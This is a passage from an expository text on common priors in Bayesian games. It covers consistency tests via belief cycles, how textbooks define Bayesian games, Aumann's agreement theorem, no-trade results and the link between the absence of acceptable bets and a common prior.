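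In many models some combinations of types cannot occur, so the table has gaps. A more general test starts from a list of states. Each player's information divides the list into *information sets*, which are groups of states that she cannot tell apart. A link joins two states whenever some player cannot tell them apart, and its label is the probability she gives the second state divided by the probability she gives the first. A cycle is a path of links that returns to its starting point. If there is a common prior, the labels along any cycle must multiply to 1, because a state cannot be more or less likely than itself. In the inconsistent market, the four cells formed a cycle whose product was 4/9.

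Rodrigues-Neto also proved the converse, so a common prior exists exactly when every cycle passes. Harsanyi had already used a similar condition for his own type spaces, according to *How common are common priors?* (Hellman and Samet, 2012). Checking every cycle in a large game would be laborious, but Hellwig (2013), in an addendum to *From posteriors to priors via cycles*, showed that checking cycles of at most four links is enough if every information set of each player overlaps with every information set of the others. The market with ten types per player meets this condition, so checking its two-by-two blocks was enough.

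The test can also be set out as a system of equations, as Bonanno (2024) does in the textbook *Game Theory*. In his example there are five states, *a* to *e*. Individual 1 cannot tell *a*, *b* and *c* apart, or *d* from *e*. Individual 2 cannot tell *a* from *b* or *c* from *d*, but recognises *e*. They hold these beliefs within their information sets:

| | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *e* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
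| **Individual 1** | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **Individual 2** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

Let the unknown prior probabilities be p_a to p_e. Both individuals' beliefs require p_a = 2p_b. Individual 1's also require p_b = p_c and p_d = p_e, and Individual 2's also require p_d = 2p_c. Since the five probabilities must add up to 1, the solution is 2/8, 1/8, 1/8, 2/8 and 2/8. The two sets of beliefs could have conflicted only over *a* and *b*, the one pair that neither individual can tell apart. If Individual 2 had thought *a* and *b* equally likely, the equations would have had no solution.

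Comparing people two at a time can miss an inconsistency in their beliefs, as Bonanno shows with an example of three individuals and three states. The first cannot tell *b* from *c* and thinks them equally likely. The second cannot tell *a* from *b* and thinks them equally likely. The third cannot tell *a* from *c* and thinks *a* three times as likely as *c*. No two of them are unsure about the same pair of states, so no two contradict each other. But the first two individuals' beliefs together imply that *a* and *c* are equally likely, which contradicts the third's belief, so no common prior fits all three.

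Bonanno calls people with consistent beliefs "like-minded". Intuitively, they would agree if they had the same information, but he finds this hard to define. We can use Bayes's rule to work out what Individual 1 would believe if he learned everything Individual 2 knows, but not what she would believe if she knew as little as he does, because the rule doesn't cover removing information. A common prior avoids this problem by supplying beliefs from before either of them learned anything.

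### One prior or many

If the beliefs pass the test, the links from any starting state also determine the prior probability of each state they reach, relative to the starting state. A game is *connected* if these links reach every state. The requirement that probabilities add up to 1 then determines the whole prior, so a connected game has at most one common prior when every type gives positive probability to every state in her information set. Harsanyi proved uniqueness for his type spaces in Theorem III, the main theorem of *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*.

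R∗ is only "essentially" unique because some games split into separate parts. Suppose the local utility supplies either gas or coal, both firms heat their furnaces with whichever it supplies, and the fuel is common knowledge between the owners. Each owner then has four types, low-cost and high-cost for each fuel. Ada's gas types never face Ben's coal types, or her coal types his gas types, so the possible cells form two separate blocks of four.

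Beliefs determine the relative probabilities inside each block, but not how likely gas is compared with coal, because every type already knows which fuel the firms use. If the beliefs in both blocks are consistent, R∗ can give the gas block any weight from 0 to 1 and the coal block the rest without changing what any type believes. Harsanyi called such a game decomposable and its pieces component games.

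Hellman and Samet mention another way to understand uniqueness, which Samet proposed in 1998. The common prior of a connected game can be seen as the long-run behaviour of a random process called a Markov chain. In the market with one fuel, the process starts from any pair of owners. It keeps Ada's type and redraws Ben's using her beliefs, then keeps Ben's type and redraws Ada's using his, and continues to alternate. The frequencies settle at the same values wherever the process starts.

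With the first set of beliefs, where both odds ratios are 4, the process eventually produces two low-cost owners 1/3 of the time, matching the common prior. With the inconsistent beliefs, it produces them 1/3 of the time just after a redraw of Ben's type and 3/8 of the time just after a redraw of Ada's, so no single table can match both frequencies.

### When consistency is automatic and when it is rare

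In the inconsistent market, a leak of information can restore consistency. Let a low-cost Ada always find out Ben's costs, while a high-cost Ada does not and Ben finds out nothing about hers. The low-cost Ada is no longer unsure about Ben, so the link between the two cells in the top row disappears and the cycle is broken. Three beliefs remain, and they fit the following prior:

| | Ben low-cost | Ben high-cost |
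|---|---|---|
| **Ada low-cost** | 9/20 | 2/20 |
| **Ada high-cost** | 3/20 | 6/20 |

Any other values of the three beliefs would have fitted some prior too. *Self-Consistency and Common Prior in Non-Partitional Knowledge Models* (Fiorini and Rodrigues-Neto, 2014) states the general rule that if there are no cycles, consistency holds whatever the probabilities are.

Hellman and Samet call a connected information structure *tight* if giving any player any more information would create new common knowledge. The market after the leak is an example. If the high-cost Ada also learned Ben's costs, those costs would become common knowledge. Hellman and Samet prove that, with finitely many states, every possible set of beliefs is consistent if the structure is tight. If the structure is not tight, the consistent sets of beliefs are "nowhere dense", meaning that every range of beliefs, however small,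 contains a smaller range in which all the beliefs are inconsistent.

A connected structure with *n* players is tight exactly when its information sets total (*n* − 1) × (number of states) + 1, the most it can have while remaining connected. The original market has four states and four information sets, one short of the five it needs, and the leak added the fifth. If each player has ten types, there are 100 states and 20 information sets, so the market is 81 short, which is also the number of equations. Hellman (2012), in *Common Priors and Uncommon Priors*, compares the jump at the threshold to a phase change.

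Harsanyi defined consistency for type spaces in which every combination of types is a state. When at least two players have more than one type, these spaces always fall on the side of the threshold where consistency is exceptional. Nyarko (2010) reaches a similar conclusion in *Most games violate the common priors doctrine*, using a different measure of size. If we drew p₁, p₂, q₁ and q₂ at random between 0 and 1, only one value of the fourth would be consistent with the first three, and the chance of drawing it is zero. Nyarko proves that consistent beliefs have measure zero in this sense. He also finds that as the number of players grows, the dimension of the set of consistent beliefs becomes negligible relative to that of all possible beliefs. With two types per player, the ratio is 3 to 4 for two players, 7 to 18 for three and about 1 to 10 for ten.

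The title of Nyarko's paper is stronger than the theorem if "most games" means most of the situations people face. The theorem is about the set of possible beliefs, and people do not draw their beliefs from that set at random. If Ada and Ben both used the same industry statistics to learn how costs vary, and updated correctly on their own costs, their beliefs would always be consistent. The theorem does show that we should not expect consistency unless something in the players' history or reasoning produces it.

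An exact test is also sensitive to small changes in beliefs. If Ada rounds her 2/3 and 1/3 to 0.67 and 0.33, her odds ratio rises from 4 to about 4.12, and a market that had a common prior no longer has one. Measuring how far beliefs are from consistency may be more useful in practice. Hellman defines a "prior distance" and shows that it never rises as players receive more information. He also derives an upper limit on how many times their information must be refined before a common prior exists. The limit depends on the initial number of information sets, not on how far apart the beliefs were.

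With infinitely many states, beliefs can pass every cycle test and still have no common prior. For example, suppose there is one state for every integer. One player cannot tell any even number from the next number up (0 from 1, 2 from 3), and the other cannot tell any odd number from the next number up (1 from 2, 3 from 4). Each player gives probability 1/2 to each of the two states she thinks possible. There are no cycles, but a common prior would have to give every state the same weight, and infinitely many equal weights cannot add up to 1. Hellman and Samet accept such weights as an *improper* common prior and count the beliefs as consistent. Even with improper priors allowed, tightness no longer guarantees consistency in infinite spaces, although the exceptions are negligible by the measure they use.

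### Existence, full support and common knowledge

A common prior can exist without having full support (positive probability on every type) and without being common knowledge.

In the earlier example of firms that burn gas or coal, suppose the gas-burning types have consistent beliefs, with odds ratios of 4 and 4, and the coal-burning types have inconsistent beliefs, with odds ratios of 4 and 9. A prior that puts all its weight on the gas block reproduces the beliefs of every gas-burning type. The coal-burning types then have probability zero, so Bayes's rule gives no posterior to compare with their beliefs.

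Whether this prior counts as a common prior depends on how the definition treats zero probabilities. Hellman and Samet require that the prior probability of a type, multiplied by the probability that type assigns to a state, equal the prior probability of that state. For a coal-burning type this becomes 0 = 0, so the game is consistent. Bonanno's definition requires every information set to have positive prior probability, so the same game is inconsistent. If the firms burn coal, the prior that Hellman and Samet's definition allows does not constrain the beliefs of the two owners who are actually competing.

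*Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (2012) uses an intermediate definition, under which a common prior must give positive probability to every component. This excludes the prior that ignores coal, but it still allows some types within a component to have probability zero. In the market with one fuel, suppose that a low-cost Ada is certain that Ben is low-cost, and a low-cost Ben is certain that Ada is. A prior that gives probability 1 to the two low-cost types together satisfies Hellman and Samet's equation whatever the two high-cost types believe, even if their beliefs are incompatible.

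Hellman and Pintér (2025), in *Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior*, treat a common prior with full support as a separate condition. They build on Morris's proof that a finite type space has such a prior exactly when there is no bet that all the players would accept.

Every player in Harsanyi's game G∗ knows R∗, but a common prior can exist without the players knowing it. If the types and their beliefs are common knowledge, each owner can solve the equations, and in a connected game with positive beliefs they will all find the same R∗. Suppose instead that Ada and Ben both hold the beliefs 2/3 and 1/3, but Ben suspects that Ada's may be 3/4 and 1/4. Someone who knew all four of the actual numbers would find a common prior, but Ben could not.

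Splitting the states to cover Ben's doubt, as Aumann recommended, adds rows to the table, and the test must be repeated on the larger set of beliefs. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon priors require origin disputes*, notes that standard models always make priors common knowledge, so they cannot represent what players believe about where their priors came from.

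## How economics textbooks define a Bayesian game

In the market where Ada's odds ratio is 4 and Ben's is 9, no common prior fits their beliefs. The definition in Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's *Microeconomic Theory* (1995) excludes this market because it requires a Bayesian game to include one joint distribution of the players' types. The market is an ordinary Bayesian game under the definition in Osborne and Rubinstein's *A Course in Game Theory* (1994). Myerson's definition in *Game Theory* (1991) also includes it, though he finds games of this kind unnatural.

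These authors all trace the model to Harsanyi, but they disagree about where the common prior enters it, and some discuss the prior much more than others.

### One distribution for everybody

Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green define a Bayesian game by its players, their strategies, payoff functions and possible types, and a distribution F of the types. They assume that F is common knowledge because a random draw with known probabilities avoids the regress of beliefs that troubled Harsanyi. They give no separate argument that the players would agree on the probabilities.

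In *Game Theory* (1991), Fudenberg and Tirole also draw the types from one distribution that every player knows. They call this assumption standard but say it may be more plausible when nature's moves are public events such as the weather than when they determine the players' payoffs and personal characteristics. This concession is awkward because the chapter is about unknown payoffs, and its types mostly represent personal characteristics.

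Gibbons's *Game Theory for Applied Economists* (1992) is harder to classify because either of two parts of his account could fairly be taken as the definition. The first is a list that includes a belief for every type of every player, much as Harsanyi's standard form G does. Under the list alone, the inconsistent market qualifies as a Bayesian game. The second part describes the timing. Nature draws the types from a prior that is common knowledge, and each player works out her belief from it by Bayes's rule, which makes the beliefs in the list redundant. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games of Incomplete Information*, a lecture for political scientists, has the same two parts, with beliefs p₁ to pₙ in the definition and a fictitious first mover called nature in the explanation.

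Computer scientists mostly include a common prior in the definition. Shoham and Leyton-Brown define a Bayesian game twice in *Multiagent Systems* (2009), once with a set of possible games and once with types, and both definitions include a common prior. Brown University's 2025 lecture notes make two simplifying assumptions. The first is that private information concerns only payoffs, so every version of the game has the same players and actions. The notes say this is not a strong assumption, because a useless dummy action can always be added where one is missing. The second is the common prior, which the notes call "a strong assumption" but don't defend. They add that it implies any difference in beliefs comes entirely from a difference in information.

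In *A Course in Microeconomic Theory* (1990), Kreps warns that the common prior assumption has large consequences for trade between people, and he leaves others to defend it because he cannot.

### A belief for each player

Myerson starts from the types and gives each type a probability distribution over the other players' types. He treats consistency as a further property that only some games have. He observes that most games economists study are consistent and gives two reasons. Consistency makes a model simpler to define, and inconsistency often seems "a strikingly unnatural feature of a model", because the modeller has to assume differences of opinion that no difference in observations could explain. He illustrates this with two coaches who each openly expect to win. Mihai Manea's slides for a graduate course at MIT also introduce beliefs first and then add the common prior as an extra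 condition.

Myerson's first reason is about the economist's convenience. His second is persuasive only if differences of opinion need explaining and agreement does not, because a common prior is also an assumption that no observation in the model explains. Myerson himself points out that rescaling the payoffs can make an inconsistent finite game consistent, so the unnaturalness of inconsistent beliefs may come partly from how the modeller wrote the game down.

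Osborne and Rubinstein use a list of states instead. Each player *i* has a prior pᵢ over the states and a signal function, which determines what she observes in each state. Her type is the signal she receives, and her prior must give every signal a positive probability. They note that the definition lets the players' priors differ, but that "commonly they are identical", matching some objective measure.

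A prior for each player looks like a stronger requirement than Myerson's, since it also covers how likely the player is to be of each type. In fact it costs nothing. In the inconsistent market, Ada gives 2/3 to Ben's having the same cost level as hers, and Ben gives 3/4 to Ada's having the same as his. To build a prior for Ada, we can give each of her own types a weight of 1/2 and split it according to her beliefs, then do the same for Ben:

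| | Ada's prior | Ben's prior |
|---|---|---|
| **Both low-cost** | 1/3 | 3/8 |
| **Ada low-cost, Ben high-cost** | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| **Ada high-cost, Ben low-cost** | 1/6 | 1/8 |
| **Both high-cost** | 1/3 | 3/8 |

Any other positive weights on a player's own types would also work. Battigalli uses this construction, with equal weights, in a proof in his 2023 lecture. Unlike a common prior, separate priors therefore put no restriction on what the players believe. Battigalli, Catonini and De Vito (2025), in *Game Theory: Analysis of Strategic Thinking*, conclude that only each type's beliefs matter and that the priors are a convenient mathematical tool.

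Their textbook also starts with a more basic model than the others do, a game without probabilities in which payoffs depend on parameters that the players only partly know. Battigalli (2026), in *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, introduces students to the subject the same way. The textbook adds beliefs when it turns to equilibrium, because without them nobody can tell whether a player is doing as well as she can.

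They show this with a game in which Rowena knows which of two payoff tables applies and Colin does not. Colin should play one action if he thinks the first table is less than 50% likely, and the other if he thinks it is more than 50% likely. When the second table applies, Rowena's best action depends on his.

Maschler, Solan and Zamir's *Game Theory* (2013) covers the subject in two chapters. The first is *Games with incomplete information and common priors*, and the second presents the general model, in which the players' beliefs need not be consistent. Kojevnikov and Song pick out a theorem from the general chapter, on the existence of equilibrium with finitely many states, as an exception in a literature that mostly assumes a common prior. Zamir's 2008 encyclopedia article starts with the general model. It covers types, hierarchies of beliefs and the space of all possible beliefs before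 turning to common priors in its eighth section.

### What the authors attribute to Harsanyi

Osborne and Rubinstein write that Harsanyi assumes the same prior for every player, arguing that an objective mechanism for distributing information should account for all differences in what players know. This fairly summarises his G∗ but leaves out G and its subjective beliefs, so readers could easily conclude that separate priors are a later generalisation.

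The Ohio State University notes, which teach Osborne and Rubinstein's definition, present Harsanyi as an advocate of common priors and then list three doubts about the doctrine. The first is that it is "a matter of faith". The second is that, even if it is true at some level, nobody could write down the correct model, which might have to describe a player's beliefs before her DNA became part of her. The third is that the doctrine relies on the principle of insufficient reason, the controversial rule that people with no information should treat the possibilities as equally likely.

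Battigalli and his co-authors are more exact. They explain in a footnote that the common prior, as an objective distribution, belongs to Harsanyi's random-vector model and not to his general analysis of incomplete information.

| Textbook | Place of the common prior | Reason for it | What the authors credit to Harsanyi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green | In the definition | Avoids the regress of beliefs | The random draw of types |
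| Fudenberg and Tirole | In the definition | Standard practice, with a doubt | The move by nature |
| Gibbons | Enters with the timing | Follows Harsanyi | The move by nature |
| Shoham and Leyton-Brown | In the definition | Simplifies the model | Bayesian games as such |
| Brown University | In the definition | None, and a warning | Nothing; they do not name him |
| Myerson | An added property | Simplicity and naturalness | The "Bayesian form" of a game |
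| Osborne and Rubinstein | Optional, but usual in examples | Priors often match an objective measure | One prior for every player |
| Battigalli and co-authors | Optional | Plausible when a real draw takes place | Subjective beliefs, with a common prior in one model |

### Incomplete information and a real draw

Battigalli and his co-authors distinguish two situations that have the same mathematics. In a game with *asymmetric information* about a chance move, a random event, such as the shuffling of a deck, happens before play, and each player then sees part of the result. In a game with incomplete information there is no such event, and the ex ante stage is "a useful theoretical fiction". They object that many scholars neglect this difference because the formulas are identical. The difference is easiest to overlook when the prior is part of the definition. Battigalli (2026), in *Multistage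 Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, makes the same distinction for games with several rounds.

The terminology is also confusing. Osborne and Rubinstein title their section on the subject "Strategic Games with Imperfect Information", although Harsanyi's term for players' ignorance of each other's characteristics was "incomplete information". Battigalli also complains that economists often leave it unclear whether a type is only private information or also represents opinions that go beyond it.

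Players have an obvious distribution to agree on when a deck has been shuffled, but it is much less clear what a common prior would mean if Ada has always owned her firm and known her costs. Gul and Aumann later argued over this question. Defining every Bayesian game by a draw with known odds can therefore make the common prior assumption look like a harmless description of the rules. Fudenberg and Tirole's remark about the weather shows that they saw the problem, though they kept the definition.

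Battigalli and his co-authors agree that the interpretation makes no difference for finding equilibria. It can matter for *rationalizability*, a weaker method of prediction. This method discards every action that is not a best reply to any belief about the other players, then repeats the step with the remaining actions.

In their example, Rowena knows which of two equally likely states has occurred and Colin does not. Her payoffs are the same in both states. Action *a* earns her 3 if Colin plays *c* and 0 if he plays *d*, action *b* earns her 0 if he plays *c* and 3 if he plays *d*, and action *m* earns her 2 whatever he does. Colin always gets 2 from *d*. Action *c* earns him 3 if Rowena plays *a* in the first state or *b* in the second, and 0 otherwise.

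Suppose there is a real draw and Rowena plans for both states in advance, with one belief about what Colin will do. Action *a* is best only if she gives *c* a probability of at least 2/3, and *b* is best only if she gives *c* a probability of at most 1/3, so she never plans to play *a* in one state and *b* in the other. Unless she does, Colin can expect at most 3/2 from *c*, so he plays *d* and she plays *b* in both states.

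Now suppose there was no draw. The two types of Rowena are two people she might be, and each may have her own view of Colin. One can play *a* while the other plays *b*, so *c* might earn Colin 3, and the method rules out nothing. Battigalli and his co-authors find this gap disturbing. The gap also depends on an independence restriction: if Rowena plans ahead, she must not expect Colin's choice to vary with a state he cannot see.

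### A list of priors that everybody knows

A definition without a common prior can still contain a doubtful assumption. Osborne and Rubinstein's version requires the players' priors to be common knowledge, as Aumann argued for games of this kind. Battigalli and his co-authors find this odd because players cannot look into each other's minds. If Ben's prior is just his opinion, it is not very plausible that Ada knows it, and even less plausible that the whole list of priors is common knowledge.

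They replace "common knowledge" with the weaker term *transparent*, which means true and commonly believed. They also describe transparency as reasonable in Harsanyi's prior-lottery model, where everyone knows the population statistics. But everyone in that model then has good reason to use those statistics, so the most convincing case for a commonly known list of priors is one in which the priors agree.

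When a player is unsure of another's beliefs, the model needs more types. Battigalli and his co-authors return to the example of Rowena and Colin. Whichever payoff table applies, Rowena now thinks it equally likely that Colin gives the first table a probability of 3/4 or 1/3. In equilibrium, Colin plays *d* if his probability is 3/4 and *c* if it is 1/3. If the second table applies, Rowena chooses *b* because she expects 1 from it and only 1/2 from *a*.

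This example has no common prior, because the two players' odds ratios differ. Rowena's beliefs about Colin do not depend on what she knows, so her ratio is 1. Colin's odds on the first table are 3 for one type and 1/2 for the other, so his ratio is 6. The example is solved without difficulty, though Mas-Colell, Whinston and Green's definition would exclude it.

It is harder to tell whether one can always add enough types because, as Osborne and Rubinstein explain, a player's belief is a distribution over the payoffs and the other players' possible beliefs, so each set of possible beliefs is defined in terms of the others. They and Myerson both rely on a 1985 theorem by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir, which shows that, under some technical conditions, a large enough set of types exists. Myerson concludes that an accurate model of a given conflict may be extremely difficult to build,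 but that nobody will be able to prove that no Bayesian game describes it. The theorem does not require the players' beliefs to be consistent.

Morris (2018), in *Taking Incomplete Information Seriously*, a lecture subtitled "The Misunderstanding of John Harsanyi", argues that economists learned from this result that a large enough type space needs no assumptions about common knowledge, but then went back to small type spaces that make such assumptions implicitly. Morris asks whether this was "a little 'bait and switch'". He gives the example of independent types. If Ada's type gives her no information about Ben's, all her types have the same belief about him, so her belief about his costs is common knowledge.

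His complaint applies to authors on both sides. Osborne and Rubinstein's definition allows separate priors, but their main example, an auction, has a common one. Every bidder believes that each rival's valuation comes independently from the same distribution, and these beliefs are common knowledge. In their other worked example, both players assign probability 1/3 to each of three states. The lecture notes they distributed at Princeton in 2001 contain three examples (a dispute, a panel of medical experts and two machines exchanging messages), and the players have common beliefs in all of them.

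Morris uses an investment game to show that such assumptions can determine the result. Ann and Bob each choose whether to invest. Investing earns a player θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 otherwise, while not investing earns 0. If it is common knowledge that θ is 0.7 for both, for example, there is an equilibrium in which both invest and another in which neither does.

Now each player knows only their own θ, which is a shared unknown quantity plus a little private noise. Each still has a good idea of the other's θ, but these values are no longer common knowledge. If both invest only above some cut-off, a player exactly at the cut-off thinks the other is 50% likely to be above it. Investing is then worth θ − 1/2 on average, so the cut-off must be 1/2. Morris proves that no other behaviour is rationalizable, so both invest at 0.7. He criticises this model too, because it makes the distribution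 of the noise common knowledge.

### Why the common prior stays in the classroom

The common prior keeps games small enough to solve. With ten players of two types each, a common prior takes about a tenth as many numbers to specify as separate beliefs do. If the types are also independent, ten numbers are enough, and if every player's type has the same distribution, one is enough. Morris criticises small type spaces, but a class can analyse them in an hour.

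Battigalli and his co-authors themselves use a common prior for the first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what she bid. Suppose two bidders have valuations spread evenly between 0 and 1. If one expects her rival to bid half his valuation, a bid of *a* wins whenever his valuation is below 2*a*. At a valuation of *v*, her expected gain is therefore 2*a*(*v* − *a*), which is largest when *a* is half of *v*. So if each bidder expects the other to bid half, both are right. With *n* bidders the fraction is (*n* − 1)/*n*, or four-fifths for five bidders. If the bidders disagreed about how valuations are distributed, each would have to work out a different bidding rule for every rival, and there would usually be no such formula to teach.

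The equilibrium in Osborne and Rubinstein's auction does not depend on the common prior. The winner pays the second-highest bid, and bidding one's true valuation is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do. Truthful bidding would therefore remain an equilibrium however much the bidders' priors about valuations differed.

The Brown instructors generalise this idea. In an *ex-post equilibrium*, each player's action is a best reply to the others' strategies whatever types they turn out to have, so the players need no prior. But such an equilibrium may not exist. In one of their games, it would require both players to choose D if player 1 is of one type and C if she is of the other. Player 2 cannot see her type, so none of his strategies is a best reply in both cases. With a prior, he could weigh the two possibilities, and a Bayesian equilibrium would exist.

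An economist could also leave beliefs unspecified and consider every equilibrium that some set of types and beliefs would support. Battigalli and his co-authors prove that the actions played in these equilibria are exactly the rationalizable ones, so assuming equilibrium adds nothing to the predictions that follow from rationality and common belief in rationality. To get sharper predictions, a textbook author has to restrict beliefs, and a common prior is the shortest such restriction to write down.

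## Disagreement and betting as tests of consistency

If players share a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge that they assign different probabilities to the same event. In the market where Ada's odds ratio is 4 and Ben's is 9, Ada assigns probability 2/3 to the two firms having the same cost level and Ben assigns 3/4, whatever their own costs are. Since neither probability depends on private information, the disagreement is common knowledge, so Ada and Ben cannot share a common prior. They could also make a bet on the event that both expect to gain from, whatever their costs. Economists have shown that in finite models, players' beliefs are consistent with a common prior exactly when no such bet exists.

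### The agreement theorem

In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal, even if the two people base them on quite different information. He published the result "with some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial.

Let P be the set of states we can reach from the true state through a chain of links, each joining two states that one of the two people cannot tell apart. Something is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout P. Every information set lies either entirely inside P or entirely outside it, so P consists of whole information sets of person 1, labelled P₁, P₂ and so on.

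Now suppose it is common knowledge that person 1 gives an event A the probability q₁. She must then give it q₁ in every one of these sets, so under the prior *p*,

p(A and Pⱼ) = q₁ × p(Pⱼ)

for each *j*. Adding up these equations gives p(A and P) = q₁ × p(P), so q₁ is the prior probability of A given P. The same argument applies to person 2's information sets and shows that q₂ is also the prior probability of A given P. The two posteriors are therefore equal.

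In the market, P is the whole table. Under a common prior, the probability of matching costs would have to be an average of the probabilities assigned by the low-cost Ada and the high-cost Ada. Both assign 2/3, so it would have to be 2/3. It would also have to be an average of the probabilities assigned by the other player's two types, which are both 3/4. It can't equal both 2/3 and 3/4, so there is no common prior.

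The theorem fails if the two people merely know each other's posteriors. In Aumann's example there are four equally likely states, *a* to *d*, and the event is "*a* or *d*". Person 1 knows only whether the state is one of *a* and *b* or one of *c* and *d*, and person 2 knows only whether it is *d*. If the state is *a*, person 1 gives the event probability 1/2, person 2 gives it 1/3, and each can work out the other's posterior. But person 2 thinks the state might be *c*, in which case person 1 could not rule out *d*, where person 2's posterior would be 1. So person 2 is not sure that person 1 knows person 2's posterior, and that posterior is not common knowledge.

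### Two coaches

Myerson gives the example of two teams about to play each other, where it is common knowledge that each coach gives their own team a 2/3 chance of winning. The first coach then gives the second team at most a 1/3 chance, while the second coach gives it 2/3, so they cannot have a common prior. Myerson adds that in a consistent model, both coaches can be this confident as long as their confidence is not common knowledge.

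A table in Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, shows how this can happen. They use it for a bet between two traders, but the numbers suit the coaches exactly. Let there be a scouting report with five possible findings, and let both coaches start with this prior:

| Finding | Team 1 wins | Team 2 wins |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **2** | 0.05 | 0.15 |
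| **3** | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **4** | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| **5** | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Coach 1 learns only which of these groups contains the finding: {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5}. Coach 2 learns only whether it is in {1}, {2, 3} or {4, 5}. Suppose the finding is 3. Coach 1 adds up rows 3 and 4, which give 0.20 to her team and 0.10 to the other, so she puts her team's chance at 2/3. Coach 2 adds up rows 2 and 3 and also puts his team's chance at 2/3. Coach 1 does not know that his figure is 2/3, because she cannot rule out a finding of 4, in which case it would be 5/9.

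If the coaches tell each other their probabilities, the disagreement disappears. Coach 1 says 2/3 only when she has seen "3 or 4", and coach 2 says 2/3 only when he has seen "2 or 3". Each can then work out that the finding is 3, and both revise their probabilities to 1/2.

Two people with the same prior may still disagree after exchanging posteriors once. Aumann imagines two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias. One privately sees three heads and a tail, and the other sees one head and three tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are 2/3 and 1/3. But a person who had seen a single head would also say 2/3, so neither can tell from the other's probability how many tosses the other saw, and their revised probabilities may differ. Aumann's result implies that if they keep exchanging posteriors, they will revise them until they are equal.

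Real coaches often go on disagreeing in public. Aumann thought such cases might be evidence against common priors, but not conclusive evidence, since people who respect each other's judgment may still suspect each other of systematic errors. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) lists assumptions that the proof uses but the usual statement of the theorem leaves out. Among them are that both people commonly know which prior they share, and that they commonly know each of them updates it by conditioning on what she learns. These assumptions are part of the model in a type space, so common knowledge of a disagreement proves inconsistency there, but between two actual coaches it could also mean that each thinks the other reasons badly.

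### Why differences in information do not lead to trade

Suppose the finding is 3 again, and someone proposes that the coaches bet $1 on the match at even odds. Each coach expects to gain about 33 cents, so both accept if they reason no further.

Coach 1 learns nothing from coach 2's willingness to bet, because she knows that the finding is 3 or 4 and he would accept in either case. So she still accepts, and coach 2 reasons the same way and also accepts.

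Milgrom and Stokey then let the coaches think through every possible finding. If the finding is 1, coach 2 knows this and refuses, because his team has only a 1/5 chance of winning. So when coach 1 sees "1 or 2", the bet can go ahead only if the finding is 2, where her team has a 1/4 chance, and she should refuse. For the same reason, coach 2 should refuse when he sees "4 or 5". The bet can then go ahead only at 3, where the teams' chances are even and neither coach expects to gain, so coaches who are even slightly averse to risk decline.

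Their general theorem applies the same idea to any exchange of goods. It makes three assumptions about the traders before they receive private information:

- They are risk-neutral or risk-averse.
- They have no mutually beneficial trades left to make, because they have already traded on everything that affects their payoffs, such as the weather.
- Their beliefs are *concordant*, which means roughly that they agree on how to interpret new information.

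The traders then receive their private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone is willing to make it, then everyone is indifferent between making it and not trading. If all the traders are strictly risk-averse, no trade takes place. Milgrom and Stokey mention that the economist Milton Harris called this the Groucho Marx theorem, after Marx's joke that he would not join any club that would have him as a member.

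*Trade and Information* (Morris 2009) gives the proof in steps that follow Aumann's. If the traders' willingness to trade is common knowledge, they are willing in every state of some set P. A trader who would accept the trade in each of her information sets inside P would also accept it if P were all she knew. The traders could therefore have agreed in advance to make this trade whenever P occurred, and at least one of them would have gained, which contradicts the assumption that they had no such trades left.

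Concordance is weaker than a common prior because it allows two grain traders to disagree about how likely a drought is, provided they agree on how likely each crop report would be in a drought and in a wet year. Their disagreement does not lead them to trade after the report, because they already traded on that disagreement before it.

As in Aumann's theorem, common knowledge is essential. Morris notes that trade remains possible even if the traders know that everyone is willing to trade, know that everyone knows it, and so on for any fixed number of steps. Approximate versions of the theorem hold if everyone is nearly certain that everyone is willing, nearly certain that everyone is nearly certain of this, and so on without end.

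### A bet that both owners want

Ada and Ben can bet on whether their costs match. Suppose Ben wins $1 from Ada if they do and pays her $2.50 if they do not. Their expected gains are

- Ben: 3/4 × $1 − 1/4 × $2.50 = $0.125
- Ada: 1/3 × $2.50 − 2/3 × $1 ≈ $0.167

These figures are the same for both of Ada's types and both of Ben's. All four types would accept, so neither owner learns anything from the other's acceptance, and the reasoning that stopped the coaches does not apply. Both owners would also accept the bet with any mismatch payment between $2 and $3.

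The bet requires someone to check the costs. Morris makes this point with two traders, Alice and Bob, who have the same probabilities and bet at the same odds, with stakes of $24 and $60. In the market, suppose Ada's costs become public and the owners rely on Ben to declare his. He expects to gain 12.5 cents if he is honest and to lose about $1.63 if he lies, so he tells the truth.

If instead Ben's costs become public and Ada declares hers, she expects to gain about 17 cents by telling the truth and $1.33 by lying, because she thinks a false declaration will probably produce a "mismatch". Ben should expect her to lie, so he should refuse the bet. Players with inconsistent beliefs may therefore not bet when nobody can verify their types. The theorems below avoid this problem by assuming that payments can depend on the true state.

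### From the absence of bets to a common prior

Aumann's theorem gives only a necessary condition, since beliefs can be inconsistent even if the players do not openly disagree about the probability of any single event. Extending the test from events to bets gives a condition that is also sufficient. A bet assigns each player a payoff in every state, and the players' payoffs in each state add up to zero. A finite type space has a common prior exactly when no bet gives every player a positive expected payoff in every state.

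Samet (1998), in *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets*, gives a short proof of the result and credits it to Stephen Morris and, independently, Yossi Feinberg, who covered compact type spaces as well as finite ones. The two-player case also follows from work by Giacomo Bonanno and Klaus Nehring.

The easy half of the proof shows that a common prior rules out any bet that gives every type a positive expected payoff. Suppose there were such a bet. A player's expected payoff under the prior is an average of her types' expected payoffs, so it would be positive for every player. But the payoffs add up to zero in every state, so the players' expected payoffs under the common prior must also add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

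The other half depends on geometry. List the cells of the market's table in the order both low-cost, only Ada low-cost, only Ben low-cost, both high-cost. The types' beliefs are then four points:

- low-cost Ada: (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0)
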